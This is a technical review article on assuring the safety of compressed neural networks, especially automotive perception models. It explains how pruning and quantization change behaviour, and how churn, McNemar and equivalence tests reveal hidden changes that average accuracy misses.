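# Safety assurance of compressed neural networks in automated driving and other safety-critical uses

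## What compression does to a perception network

Safety assurance of compressed neural networks means showing with evidence that a neural network remains safe to use after engineers have made it smaller and reduced the computation it needs. The problem arises in any machine that has little computing power on board and whose software errors can hurt people. In automated driving, it mostly concerns perception networks, which turn camera, radar or lidar data into a description of the road around the vehicle.

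Engineers train a perception network, called the baseline network, on large servers, usually with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Before deployment in a vehicle, they compress it by deleting parts of it, storing its numbers with fewer bits, or training a smaller network to imitate it, and they often combine these methods. The compressed network computes a slightly different function, so test results for the baseline network are only indirect evidence about the compressed network in the vehicle.

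### Outputs and hardware limits

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. A segmentation network labels every pixel, and the vehicle's software uses the road pixels to work out free space, the area the vehicle can drive into. One network can do several of these jobs. *Multi-Task Network Pruning and Embedded Optimization for Real-time Deployment in ADAS* (Dellinger, Mendoza Barrenechea and colleagues, 2021) describes a driver-assistance network from the supplier Valeo that detects vehicles, two-wheelers and people, segments road, lane markings and kerbs, and flags dirt or water on the lens.

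That network had to run on a chip drawing less than 10 watts, since the housing must shed nearly all of that power as heat. The network had to process images from four fisheye cameras ten times a second, and its share of the chip was 14 megabytes of memory and 1 gigabyte per second of memory traffic. These limits left room for about 3.5 billion floating-point operations (3.5 GFLOPs) per pass, but the trained network needed 6.0 GFLOPs.

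Other vehicles carry far more computing power. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025), which presents an industry benchmark for automotive computing hardware, reports that current chips perform five to one thousand trillion operations per second and draw tens to hundreds of watts. But developers use larger chips to run larger networks on larger images, so the pressure to compress remains. On a data-centre graphics processor, the benchmark's reference object detector had a tail latency of 592 milliseconds for 8-megapixel images, meaning that 99.9% of images took no longer than that. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about eight metres in that time.

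Using fewer bits per number eases all of these limits. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm calculate in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) that going from 32 to 8 bits cuts the memory for a network's numbers by a factor of 4 and the computation for its matrix multiplications by a factor of up to 16.

### How engineers score a detector

Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object, meaning they overlap enough with a box drawn by a human labeller. Both depend on the confidence threshold, because the vehicle's software discards any box that scores below it. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses.

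Mean average precision (mAP) does not depend on choosing a single confidence threshold. For each class, the evaluator steps through all thresholds, plots precision against recall and takes the area under the curve. The mAP is the mean of these areas over the classes. This is convenient for comparing networks, but a vehicle runs its network at a fixed threshold. If that threshold is 0.5 and compression lowers all confidences slightly, a distant pedestrian's confidence could fall from 0.52 to 0.48, and the pedestrian's box would disappear. The mAP may not change, because it depends only on how the boxes rank against each other.

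A failure mode is a recognisable way for a detector to fail, such as missing pedestrians partly hidden behind parked cars. A slice is a defined part of the test data that an evaluator can score separately, such as pedestrians at night beyond 40 metres. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, including roads, weather and speeds, in which a driving system is meant to work, and it determines which slices matter. A small slice contributes little to an average over the whole test set. Two networks with equal averages can also miss different objects, which is called churn and is covered in the next section.

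### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes the parts of a trained network that seem to contribute least. Engineers usually score every candidate part, delete those with the lowest scores, and then train the remaining network a little longer (fine-tuning). They can do this once or repeat it in small steps.

Unstructured pruning sets many individual weights to zero but keeps the network's shape. This saves storage, but it saves time only on hardware that can skip the zeros, which most chips cannot do. Structured pruning removes whole filters, channels, attention heads or layers. The next layer then has fewer inputs to process, so the network runs faster on ordinary hardware. *Model Compression Techniques for Scalable Deployment of Generative AI in Automotive Systems* (Thirunavukkarasu, Helms and colleagues, 2026), a review by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the suppliers Valeo, ZF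 and Aptiv, favours structured pruning because the pruned network runs on the controllers that vehicles already have.

The scoring rule can affect safety. Some rules use only the weights, such as the sum of their absolute values in each filter. Others use how often a filter's output is zero on sample images. A filter that outputs zero on nearly every sample image gets a low score under such a rule, but it may matter for some rare kind of object.

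How far a network can be compressed depends on how oversized it was. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods from German car makers, suppliers and research institutes, reports that one combination of pruning and quantization shrank the early image classifier AlexNet 35-fold without loss of accuracy. The same method shrank SqueezeNet, which was already fifty times smaller than AlexNet, only about 10-fold. Compression factors from old, oversized classifiers are therefore a poor guide to how far a compact automotive network can be compressed.

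Distillation trains a new, smaller network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's full set of class probabilities, which carry more information than the correct answer alone. Engineers can design the student to suit the chip. But its weights do not correspond one-to-one to the teacher's, so nothing in its construction limits how far the two networks can differ on an input outside the training data.

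### Quantization

Quantization replaces each real number with one of a small set of evenly spaced values. With 8 bits there are 256 of them. In the general form that *OneComp* (2026), a paper on compressing generative models, sets out, a real number x becomes an integer q as follows:

q = clamp(round(x / s) + z, lowest code, highest code)

The chip stores q. The inverse gives the real value that q stands for:

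x̂ = s × (q − z)

Here s is the scale, the distance between neighbouring values, and z is the zero-point, the integer that represents real zero. "Clamp" means any result beyond the lowest or highest code becomes that code. For signed 8-bit integers (INT8), the codes run from −128 to 127. Some texts, such as *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020), define s as the reciprocal and multiply by it, which gives the same mapping.

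If a layer's values should lie within ±12.7 and z = 0, the scale is 12.7 / 127 = 0.1. Dividing 3.14 by the scale gives 31.4, which rounds to 31 and represents 3.1. The rounding error is 0.04, and for any value inside the range it is at most half the scale, or 0.05. Dividing 15.0 by the scale gives 150, which is above the highest code, so the chip stores 127, which represents 12.7. The resulting clipping error is 2.3, and it grows without limit as the value increases.

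Engineers can trade range against precision. If they double the range to ±25.4, the scale becomes 0.2 and 15.0 is represented exactly, but 3.14 now becomes 3.2 and all other values are rounded to coarser steps too. When values are never negative, as after the common ReLU function, a zero-point of z = −128 lets the same 256 codes cover 0 to 25.5 at the finer step of s = 0.1.

The weights of a trained network are fixed, so their ranges are known in advance. The values passing between layers, called activations, depend on the input image. In post-training quantization (PTQ), engineers run a sample of inputs, the calibration images, through the trained network and use the recorded activations to set a range for each layer. They can use the smallest and largest values observed, which avoids clipping on those images but can make the whole grid coarser because of one outlier. They can also clip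 a small percentage of the largest values, or search for the range with the least total error. The ranges are usually frozen after this step. On the vehicle, the chip multiplies 8-bit numbers, adds the products in a 32-bit register and converts the sum back to 8 bits for the next layer. This conversion adds new rounding error at every layer.

Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates this rounding during training. Each forward pass rounds weights and activations as the chip would. Training updates the weights using gradients, but the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the software computes gradients as if rounding left its input unchanged (the straight-through estimator). Training can then find weights for which rounding least harms the training objective. QAT needs the training data and the training pipeline, and Nagel and colleagues find it worthwhile mainly below 8 bits.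 Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues concentrate on PTQ because it needs neither, and they describe quantization to 8 bits as arguably the most directly deployable method for vehicles, since automotive chips support the arithmetic natively.

Converting a network to 8-bit integers can still ruin its accuracy. MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, scored 71.72% on the ImageNet photograph collection in floating point but 0.12% after a plain INT8 conversion, close to random guessing among a thousand classes. Nagel and colleagues attribute the drop to some channels having far larger weights than others. Each layer used a single scale, which was set by the large channels and left the small ones with very few distinct integer values. The imbalance had been made worse by a routine step that folds the rescaling after a layer into the layer's weights, which has no effect on results in floating point.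 Evening out the ranges between neighbouring layers and moving large constant offsets into the next layer brought the INT8 score back to 70.92%. Any accuracy test would catch a collapse of that size, but small shifts that leave average accuracy nearly unchanged are harder to find.

### Inputs unlike the calibration images

Frozen ranges are set from the calibration images, so clipping can particularly affect inputs unlike those images. Suppose the calibration images were all taken in daylight and no activation in some layer exceeded 12.7. If a night scene with glaring headlights drives an activation to 15.0, the compressed network passes on 12.7 instead of the baseline network's 15.0. Every other activation above 12.7 also becomes 12.7, so the differences between them are lost.

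Recent measurements suggest that clipping is only part of the explanation, and perhaps a small part at 8 bits. Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, ran an image classifier in full precision and in 8-bit form on 5,000 images, both clean and under fifteen kinds of severe corruption. The share of images that only the full-precision network classified correctly rose from 1.08% on clean images to 3.82% on corrupted ones. The proportion of clipped activations stayed at 0.011%, and overall quantization error grew by only about 2%.

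The corruptions reduced the network's margin, the lead of its top-scoring class over the alternatives. In the full-precision network, the margin fell by 46%, from 3.78 to 2.05, so an error of the same size overturned more decisions. The corruptions also narrowed the spread of values in many channels. If a channel calibrated for ±12.7 now produces values only within ±3, it uses just 61 of its codes. Floating point would lose no resolution, because its precision scales with the size of the number. In the 6-bit version, a fifth of the channels that Cha and colleagues measured lost at least half a bit of resolution from this narrowing.

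These results come from the last four blocks of one type of classifier, and an input that pushes activations upward would still cause clipping. But the results do mean that a log of clipped values on the vehicle would be a weak warning signal. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) supports the general pattern, finding that original and quantized networks tend to disagree more often once the test data shift.

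The evidence is mixed on whether better calibration images would solve the problem. *Gradient-Based Post-Training Quantization* (2023) tested methods that tune the quantized network on the calibration images. It found that natural photographs from outside the usual distribution did little harm, but handwritten digits and white noise did harm at 4 bits. In *Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023) quantized each network 50 times with different random samples of calibration images, then repeated this with samples in which one class made up half the images. Average accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on some individual classes changed markedly. Giving a class more calibration images did not reliably help that class. The choice of calibration images can therefore matter for a class such as cyclists even when it has little effect on average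 accuracy, and there is no simple way to protect that class.

### One network from training to chip

Dellinger and colleagues applied this sequence to the Valeo network. They trained it on fisheye driving images, then removed the filters with the smallest weights in several rounds, fine-tuning after each, until the network was down to 3.5 GFLOPs. This cut the number of weights from 2.54 million to 0.74 million. After fine-tuning once more, they quantized the network. The chip's network core computes only in 16-bit integers, so they used 8 bits for some of the data travelling to and from memory and 16 bits for the rest.

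| Version of the network | Detection (mAP) | Segmentation (mean overlap) | Lens soiling (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 32-bit floating point | 70.49 | 63.42 | 79.78 |
| Pruned and fine-tuned, 32-bit | 68.17 | 62.64 | 79.97 |
| Pruned, 16-bit | 67.85 | 62.64 | 78.68 |
| Pruned, mixed 8-bit and 16-bit | 67.76 | 62.60 | 77.33 |

F1 is a score that combines precision and recall. Pruning lowered the detector's score by 2.3 points and slightly improved soiling detection. Quantization lowered the soiling detection score by 2.6 points but barely affected detection and segmentation. The results also depended on the pruning rule. A rule based on the network's internal scaling factors gave similar results for detection and segmentation down to about 4 GFLOPs but badly damaged soiling detection. A safety engineer who tracked only one of the three scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion at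 some stage. The published scores do not break detection down by class, distance or lighting.

Training a network of the final, smaller shape from scratch was no better than pruning, reaching an mAP of only 65.15. The team accepted the loss in accuracy because the final version was faster and smaller. It ran at 10.5 frames per second with 13.2 megabytes of memory, compared with 8 frames per second and 30 megabytes for the unpruned network. They left the effect on robustness, and thus on safety, to future work.

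Behaviour can change at each step after training:

- Compression deletes filters or rounds numbers, and so alters the function directly.
- Fine-tuning adjusts all the remaining weights. It restores the average score, and nothing obliges it to restore the same correct answers.
- Conversion translates the network into an exchange format such as ONNX, which describes it as a fixed graph of operations. Engineers may have to replace an operation that the target does not support.
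- Compilation turns the graph into code for one chip. The compiler merges operations, precomputes constants and schedules memory, and some tools also choose the precision.
- On the chip itself, rounding and timing can differ from the simulation on the development computer. Nagel and colleagues single out the addition of two layers' outputs as hard to simulate accurately, because the two may use different scales.

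Some of these differences are intended and others are faults; a later section on moving the network to the vehicle's chip describes them. In both cases, a score measured on the development computer is for an earlier version of the network than the one the vehicle runs.

Current practice relies heavily on average scores. In the main division of MLPerf Automotive, hardware suppliers may apply post-training quantization but not quantization-aware training. The quantized network must keep at least 99.9% of the reference network's accuracy for the two camera networks aimed at lower levels of automation, and 99% for the two larger driving networks. Shojaei and colleagues set the lower figure partly because published 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the larger networks fell short of 99.9%. That threshold therefore reflects what quantization can achieve as well as what safety might require. This is reasonable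 for a speed benchmark, but they also report strong signs that vehicle makers are adopting the benchmark in procurement.

Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues warn that pruning or aggressive low-bit quantization may degrade performance most on rare inputs, such as bad weather or pedestrians in unusual poses, without showing up in average accuracy. They do not measure this effect, and they say that validating the worst-case behaviour of compressed networks efficiently is a largely unaddressed challenge. MLPerf Automotive's list for future versions includes accuracy measures for rare and difficult objects.

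## How equal accuracy can hide changed behaviour

The original and compressed networks can have the same average accuracy even when they are right about different objects, because an object that the compressed network newly finds offsets one that it newly misses. An acceptance test based on average accuracy does not show such changes. To see them, engineers need a back-to-back test, in which they run both networks on the same inputs and compare the results item by item.

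### Net change and churn

Suppose each network gets each test item either right or wrong. For a detector, an item can be a labelled pedestrian, and "right" can mean detecting that pedestrian at the vehicle's confidence threshold. Every item then belongs in one of four cells. The letters below follow *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon paper on detecting damage to language models.

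| | Compressed network right | Compressed network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline network right | d | b (newly wrong) |
| Baseline network wrong | c (newly right) | a |

With N items in total, the baseline network's accuracy is (b + d)/N and the compressed network's is (c + d)/N. Subtracting the first from the second gives the net change:

net change = (c − b)/N

Churn is the share of items on which exactly one of the two networks is right:

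churn = (b + c)/N

The net change is zero whenever b equals c, even if both are large. Churn is zero only when b and c are both zero, which means the two networks are right on exactly the same items. The size of the net change can never exceed the churn.

Churn doesn't count items that both networks get wrong in different ways. This makes no difference when checking only whether a network found a pedestrian, but it can matter for a classifier, because mistaking a cyclist for a lamp post may have worse consequences than mistaking the cyclist for a motorcyclist.

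### An invented example

In this invented example, a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 400 of whom appear at night. The baseline network misses 500 pedestrians and the compressed network misses 510. The compressed network misses 150 pedestrians that the baseline network found, and finds 140 that the baseline network missed.

| Pedestrians | Number | Newly missed | Newly found | Net change in recall | Churn |
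|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 150 | 140 | −0.1 point | 2.9% |
| At night | 400 | 60 | 20 | −10 points | 20% |
| All others | 9,600 | 90 | 120 | +0.3 point | 2.2% |

After compression, the network's overall recall falls from 95.0% to 94.9%. It passes an acceptance test that allows a one-point drop, although its recall for pedestrians at night has fallen by 10 points. Those pedestrians make up only 4% of the test set, so the fall lowers overall recall by just 0.4 points, and small gains elsewhere offset most of that.

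Churn limits how far recall can have fallen in any slice. In the worst case, all 150 newly missed pedestrians were in the night slice, and recall there fell by 37.5 points. If the compressed network had instead newly missed 12 pedestrians and newly found 2, the net change would still be −0.1 point, but churn would be 0.14%, and recall at night could have fallen by at most 3 points. Unlike a small net change, low churn therefore gives some protection against large losses in slices that nobody thought to define.

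### How common the pattern is

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the word "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. The researchers compared 16-bit language models with versions quantized by six methods, using seven sets of questions. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. One method, which stored weights in 8 bits and kept activations at 16, caused very few flips.

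Compression can correct about as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the margin between a model's top two answers, which is smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. With one 4-bit method, a 70-billion-parameter model changed 5.0% of its right answers on an exam-style test and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Without this difference, losses would probably exceed gains, because there are usually more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question can change to another wrong one.

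A pedestrian detector could show a similar balance. If compression raises and lowers confidence scores about equally, and about as many pedestrians score just below the detection threshold as just above it, the detector will gain roughly as many detections as it loses. This tends to hold for averages over large datasets, but it may not hold within a slice of the data. If compression lowers most scores at night and raises most of them by day, the total number of detections may barely change even though the detector misses more pedestrians at night.

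*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) contains the largest collection of such comparisons. It uses published item-by-item results for 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one test. The median churn was 12.0%, while the median absolute change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different items right. In the most extreme of these, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right, so about a third of the results changed.

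Compression methods have improved. In Singh's data, median churn fell from 13.7% for volunteers' conversions of 2023-era models to 4.8% for one vendor's later releases. The net change in accuracy shrank by almost the same factor, so churn was still about five times as large as the net change. The data include only results that people chose to publish, so they are not a random sample of compressed models. Small test sets also make exact ties in accuracy more likely.

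### What carries over to perception networks

All of these figures come from language models. The definitions, the limit on slice losses and the statistical formulas below depend only on counting, so they apply to detecting pedestrians as well as to answering exam questions. The rates do not carry over, so the engineer has to measure a detector's churn on the two networks being compared. The next section covers some direct evidence from images. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports that 8-bit image classifiers that kept their accuracy still changed 2.4% to 4.1% of their decisions.

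The four-cell table also requires a fixed list of items, so it works for labelled pedestrians but not for false alarms. An engineer can count false alarms per image or per kilometre, but cannot list every place where one might have occurred. The table also does not apply to mAP, because mAP is not an average over items. Singh notes that replacing churn with the variance of the per-item differences extends the tests below to scores that vary by degree, such as how well each box overlaps its label, but he has not tried this on data.

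### A changed answer is not necessarily a harm

Churn counts improvements along with damage. A compressed network that misses 150 pedestrians the original found, but finds 140 the original missed, may be about as safe as the original. Dutta and colleagues call flips "only a warning" that may or may not lead to visibly worse performance, and they accept that accuracy can be enough when the test closely resembles actual use.

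Evidence from *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, October 2026) supports the objection. Felicio pruned one language model in two ways that changed nearly the same share of its word choices. Deleting the smallest weights lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 33.3 points. Pruning with Wanda, a rule that also takes account of the size of each weight's inputs, raised it by 4.8 points.

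However, Felicio counted changes in the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), and most of those changes need not affect whether the final answer is right. Because net change cannot exceed churn, at least 33.3% of the first pruned model's answers must have switched between right and wrong, while as few as 4.8% of the second's could have. The result is therefore a stronger argument against counting every changed output than against churn as defined here. But churn doesn't distinguish improvements from new errors. A churn of 2.9% could consist entirely of improvements, so engineers should report b and c separately.

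New detections make up for new misses only if the items are interchangeable, as exam questions usually are. Detecting a pedestrian 60 metres away on an empty pavement does not make up for missing one who steps out 10 metres ahead, and a miss lasting two seconds is more serious than one lasting a single frame. New misses also matter because developers may have studied the baseline network's failures and designed the vehicle around them, for example by relying on radar in certain conditions or by excluding some roads from the operational design domain. Those measures may not cover the compressed network's new failures, even if it makes no more errors in total.

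### Testing for a difference

With a finite test set, some of the gap between b and c is luck. The standard way to judge it is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the items on which the networks agree. If compression has not changed the true accuracy, each remaining item is as likely to have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like a fair coin toss. The test statistic is

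(b − c)²/(b + c)

and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

For all pedestrians in the invented example, the statistic is (150 − 140)²/290 = 0.34. A gap at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time. For the night slice, the statistic is (60 − 20)²/80 = 20, which would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times. Engineers who tested only the total would therefore miss the problem. Those who test many slices should expect about one false alarm for every twenty unchanged slices, unless they use a stricter threshold.

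Comparing the two models item by item also makes the test more sensitive. When true accuracy is unchanged, the standard error of the net change is √(churn/N), or 0.17 points in the example. Treating the two recall figures as coming from separate sets of pedestrians would give 0.31 points. Kübler and colleagues calculate that for typical language models this mistake overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, so real degradation can be mistaken for noise. With their one-sided version of McNemar's test, they could attribute accuracy drops as small as 0.3 points to real degradation.

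A difference that is not statistically significant does not show that two networks are equivalent. Suppose the test set had contained only 40 pedestrians at night, and the compressed network had missed 6 that the original found and found 2 that the original missed. Recall would again have fallen by 10 points. But if changes in either direction were equally likely, at least six of the eight would be new misses 14% of the time, so the drop would not be statistically significant. If a compressed network passes whenever no significant difference is found, a developer can make it more likely to pass by collecting less data.

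### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the networks differ too much, which is rejected only if the data show otherwise. Before the test, engineers set a margin m, the largest change in accuracy they would accept. They then run two one-sided tests (TOST), one to reject the possibility that the compressed network is worse by m or more, and the other to reject the possibility that it is better by m or more. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the net change to lie entirely between −m and +m.

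For all pedestrians in the example, that interval runs from about −0.4 to +0.2 points, so the compressed network passes at a margin of one point. For the night slice, it runs from about −13.6 to −6.4 points, so the network fails. With the smaller sample of 40, the interval would run from about −21 to +1 points and the network would still fail, so a shortage of data no longer lets it pass.

Singh gives the number of items to plan for:

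n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √churn / m)²

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.842 to an 80% chance that a one-sided test succeeds. For a margin of one point (m = 0.01), the test needs about 1,793 pedestrians for the whole set in the example, where churn is 2.9%, and about 12,366 for the night slice, where churn is 20%. The test set has only 400 pedestrians in the night slice, so the smallest margin that slice could support is about 5.6 points.

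The number of test items needed depends on churn, and task difficulty affects it only by changing churn. Singh found that a hard set of science questions needed 749 items at a 2-point margin, while a broader and easier exam needed 2,164, because compressed models changed more of their answers on the exam. The number is also inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin takes four times as many items. In perception, churn is likely to be higher in the slices of data that are hardest to collect, because networks tend to have smaller decision margins there.

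The 80% figure applies to each of the two tests separately, but the overall result requires passing both. If the true difference is zero, the chance of passing both with n items is only 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises that chance to 80% and increases the required number of items to about 2,480 for the whole set and 17,130 for the night slice. If a safety engineer only needs to rule out a loss, the test against improvement is unnecessary and the original formula does give 80%.

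Choosing the margin requires a judgement about safety, which cannot be derived from statistics. In the example, a drop of one percentage point in recall means 100 more missed pedestrians in every 10,000. A margin that is acceptable for distant pedestrians may be far too wide for those directly ahead.

Singh also examined how developers support claims that a compressed language model is as good as its original. He collected 17 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, and 16 met his rules for inclusion. None of the 16 had a margin declared in advance, and ten included no number. None came with item-by-item results for the tasks in question, so outsiders could not calculate the churn. Of the 11 evaluations he could assess, ten had enough items to test a 2-point margin, and the answer for the other depended on the churn he assumed. The sample is small and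 covers no perception networks. The quality thresholds in MLPerf Automotive, described earlier, do include a tolerance set in advance, but it applies to average scores.

### When the formula gives too small a number

The sample-size formula assumes that the true difference between the networks is zero. If the compressed network is slightly worse, the test has to distinguish that loss from the margin, so m is replaced by the margin minus the true loss. With a margin of one point and a true loss of half a point, the whole set in the example would need about 7,170 pedestrians, four times as many as before. The required number grows without limit as the true loss approaches the margin.

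It also assumes that items are independent, which is rarely true of driving data. If a pedestrian takes three seconds to cross the road, a camera recording ten frames a second captures them 30 times. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so if the compressed network misses the pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next. The 30 labelled boxes therefore provide much less information than boxes around 30 different pedestrians would.

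Survey statisticians correct for this with a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With 30 frames per pedestrian and an assumed correlation of 0.5 between changes in different frames, the factor is 15.5. The 1,793 boxes would become about 27,800, and a test set of 10,000 boxes would be equivalent to about 645 independent ones. Engineers can avoid the problem by treating all frames of the same pedestrian as one item. They can also calculate confidence intervals by resampling entire drives, since pedestrians filmed on the same street on the same evening also have a lot in common.

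### The noise floor

Kübler and colleagues criticise counting flips because some answers change even without compression. Computers round floating-point numbers after each operation, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Different software or a different batch size (the number of inputs processed together) can change the order of additions inside a network. The outputs then differ slightly, which can flip the answer for an item very close to a decision boundary. The rate of flips without compression is called the noise floor.

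Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured changes in behaviour in two language models that choose one answer from a fixed list. They ran the same 2,400 questions repeatedly, changing one thing at a time, and counted every changed answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another.

| What changed between the two runs | Smaller model | Larger model |
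|---|---|---|
| Restart with identical settings | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |
| Different software for running the model | 0.25–0.33% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Batch size of 8 instead of 1 | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| Different code for one type of layer | 0.42% | 0.58% |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 0.88–2.12% | 1.04–1.62% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 5.79% | 3.50–5.67% |

The effect of 4-bit quantization was clearly larger than the noise. The gentler of the two 8-bit methods changed 21 of the smaller model's answers, but restarting a 4-bit version of that model changed 20. A single test of that 8-bit method, without measuring how many answers change after a restart alone, could not have shown how many of the changes came from quantization.

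On a larger set of 31,275 questions, a 4-bit version of the larger model had a net loss of only six correct answers, but 436 answers had changed from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right. Although Blagojevich and Sunderland did not plan this analysis in advance, both counts are far above the roughly 155 answers that switching software changed on the same questions.

The floor depends heavily on the setup. One of the two programs gave identical results after every restart. With the other, three starts of the same 4-bit model were compared in pairs, and the pairs differed by 4, 22 and 22 answers, so a single repeat could have understated the floor more than fivefold. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026), an Intel study of a smaller text model, varied the batch size and input order on one machine, and none of the 2,294 answers changed.

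That study also found that rounding the weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of answers to questions like those in training, but 21.4% of answers to 800 unfamiliar questions. Of the 171 changed answers to unfamiliar questions, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right, and 71 from one wrong answer to another. Khan and Tiwari attribute the higher rate of change to the model's much smaller margins on these questions. The model scored only 37% on them, so this is an extreme case, but the result agrees with what Cha and colleagues found for corrupted images.

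The floor may be lower for the compressed network on a vehicle than for the baseline network on a server. Adding integers gives the same total in any order, so an INT8 network compiled once for one chip could repeat its results exactly, apart from any layers left in floating point. The baseline has no such guarantee, and recompiling either network can change its results. Before attributing churn to compression, engineers therefore need to measure each network's floor by running it against itself several times, with restarts and new builds, and counting the flips in each slice. Subtracting the floor from the measured churn gives only a rough estimate of the effect of compression, because changes in software and precision can cancel out on some items. In one of Blagojevich and Sunderland's comparisons, quantization alone changed 51 answers, while quantization and new software together changed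 47.

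## Experiments on image classifiers

Training a network again from different random starting weights changes some of its answers. A pruned network trained separately from its baseline will therefore disagree with it on some images even if pruning has no effect. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) accounted for this by training 30 networks at every level of pruning and comparing whole groups of networks. They say they were the first to measure how compression affects individual classes and images.

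### Populations of networks

The main experiment used ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, and the ImageNet photographs. Pruning gradually removed the smallest weights during training until 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the weights were gone. Pruned and unpruned networks trained for the same number of steps. The team also quantized networks in three ways without retraining them.

To find the affected classes, they subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on each class. This gave 30 values per class for each population, and they used a t-test to check whether the means of the two sets differed. A class counts as affected only if its accuracy falls clearly more or clearly less than the overall accuracy, so if pruning lowers both by four points, the class doesn't count.

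An image is a "pruning identified exemplar" (PIE) if the pruned networks' most frequent label for it differs from the unpruned networks' most frequent label. For example, if 20 of the 30 unpruned networks label a photograph "rock crab" and 17 of the 30 pruned networks label it "fiddler crab", the photograph is a PIE. Finding PIEs does not require the correct labels, so engineers could also look for them in unlabelled recordings.

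| Version of ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Affected classes (of 1,000) | PIEs (of 50,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned, 32-bit | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights only | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit integers throughout | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

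At 70% pruning, overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but accuracy on more than a third of the classes changed by a different amount from the average. Relative to the average, more of these classes gained than lost, but the losses were larger.

A test at the 5% level will flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, so the 58 classes flagged for 16-bit floating point are close to what would be expected with no effect. The PIE counts also appear to include a baseline of chance differences. Rounding to 16 bits changes a network very little, so most of the 2,019 PIEs found there are probably images on which the votes were nearly tied and any two populations could have differed. If so, only the PIE counts at 70% and 90% pruning clearly exceed training noise, and 8-bit quantization affected some classes without a measurable rise in PIEs.

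The size of the task also mattered. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, pruning 90% of the weights of a different network affected two classes and 216 of 10,000 images. Hooker and colleagues suspect that this network kept enough weights for such a simple task.

Comparing populations of networks can show which images pruning tends to make networks classify differently, but the vote hides changes specific to any one compressed network. This is a drawback for safety work because a vehicle runs one network.

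### What the changed images look like

The PIEs were difficult even for an unpruned network. An unpruned ResNet-50 classified 76.75% of all test images correctly, but only 39.81% of the PIEs found at 90% pruning. To find out why, the team asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images, a mixture of PIEs and others, without telling them which were which.

| What participants noted | Other images | PIEs |
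|---|---|---|
| The official label is wrong or cannot be confirmed from the image | 8.9% | 20.1% |
| Several objects, so more than one label would be reasonable | 39.5% | 59.2% |
| The class closely resembles other classes | 8.9% | 43.6% |
| Drawing, sculpture or other abstract form | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Blur, low contrast, overlaid text or similar | 14.4% | 13.7% |

Many of the changes may therefore be harmless, such as a switch between "canoe" and "paddle" for a photograph that shows both. A fifth of the PIEs had labels that a person could not confirm. Changes between classes that look alike are more worrying, because many tasks, such as reading speed-limit signs, require telling similar classes apart.

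### Errors in subgroups

ImageNet has no labels for groups of people. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) therefore used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labels for sex, age and other attributes. They trained the smaller ResNet-18 to classify people as blond or not blond. Average accuracy was 94.73% before pruning, 94.81% with 50% of the weights removed, 94.07% with 90% removed and 93.39% with 95% removed.

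The published results give error rates for the unpruned networks and the relative change at 95% pruning. The table converts those changes into error rates.

| Group | Wrongly called blond: before | Wrongly called blond: 95% pruned | Blonds missed: before | Blonds missed: 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 3.1% | 22.0% | 29.6% |
| Men | 0.9% | 1.4% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
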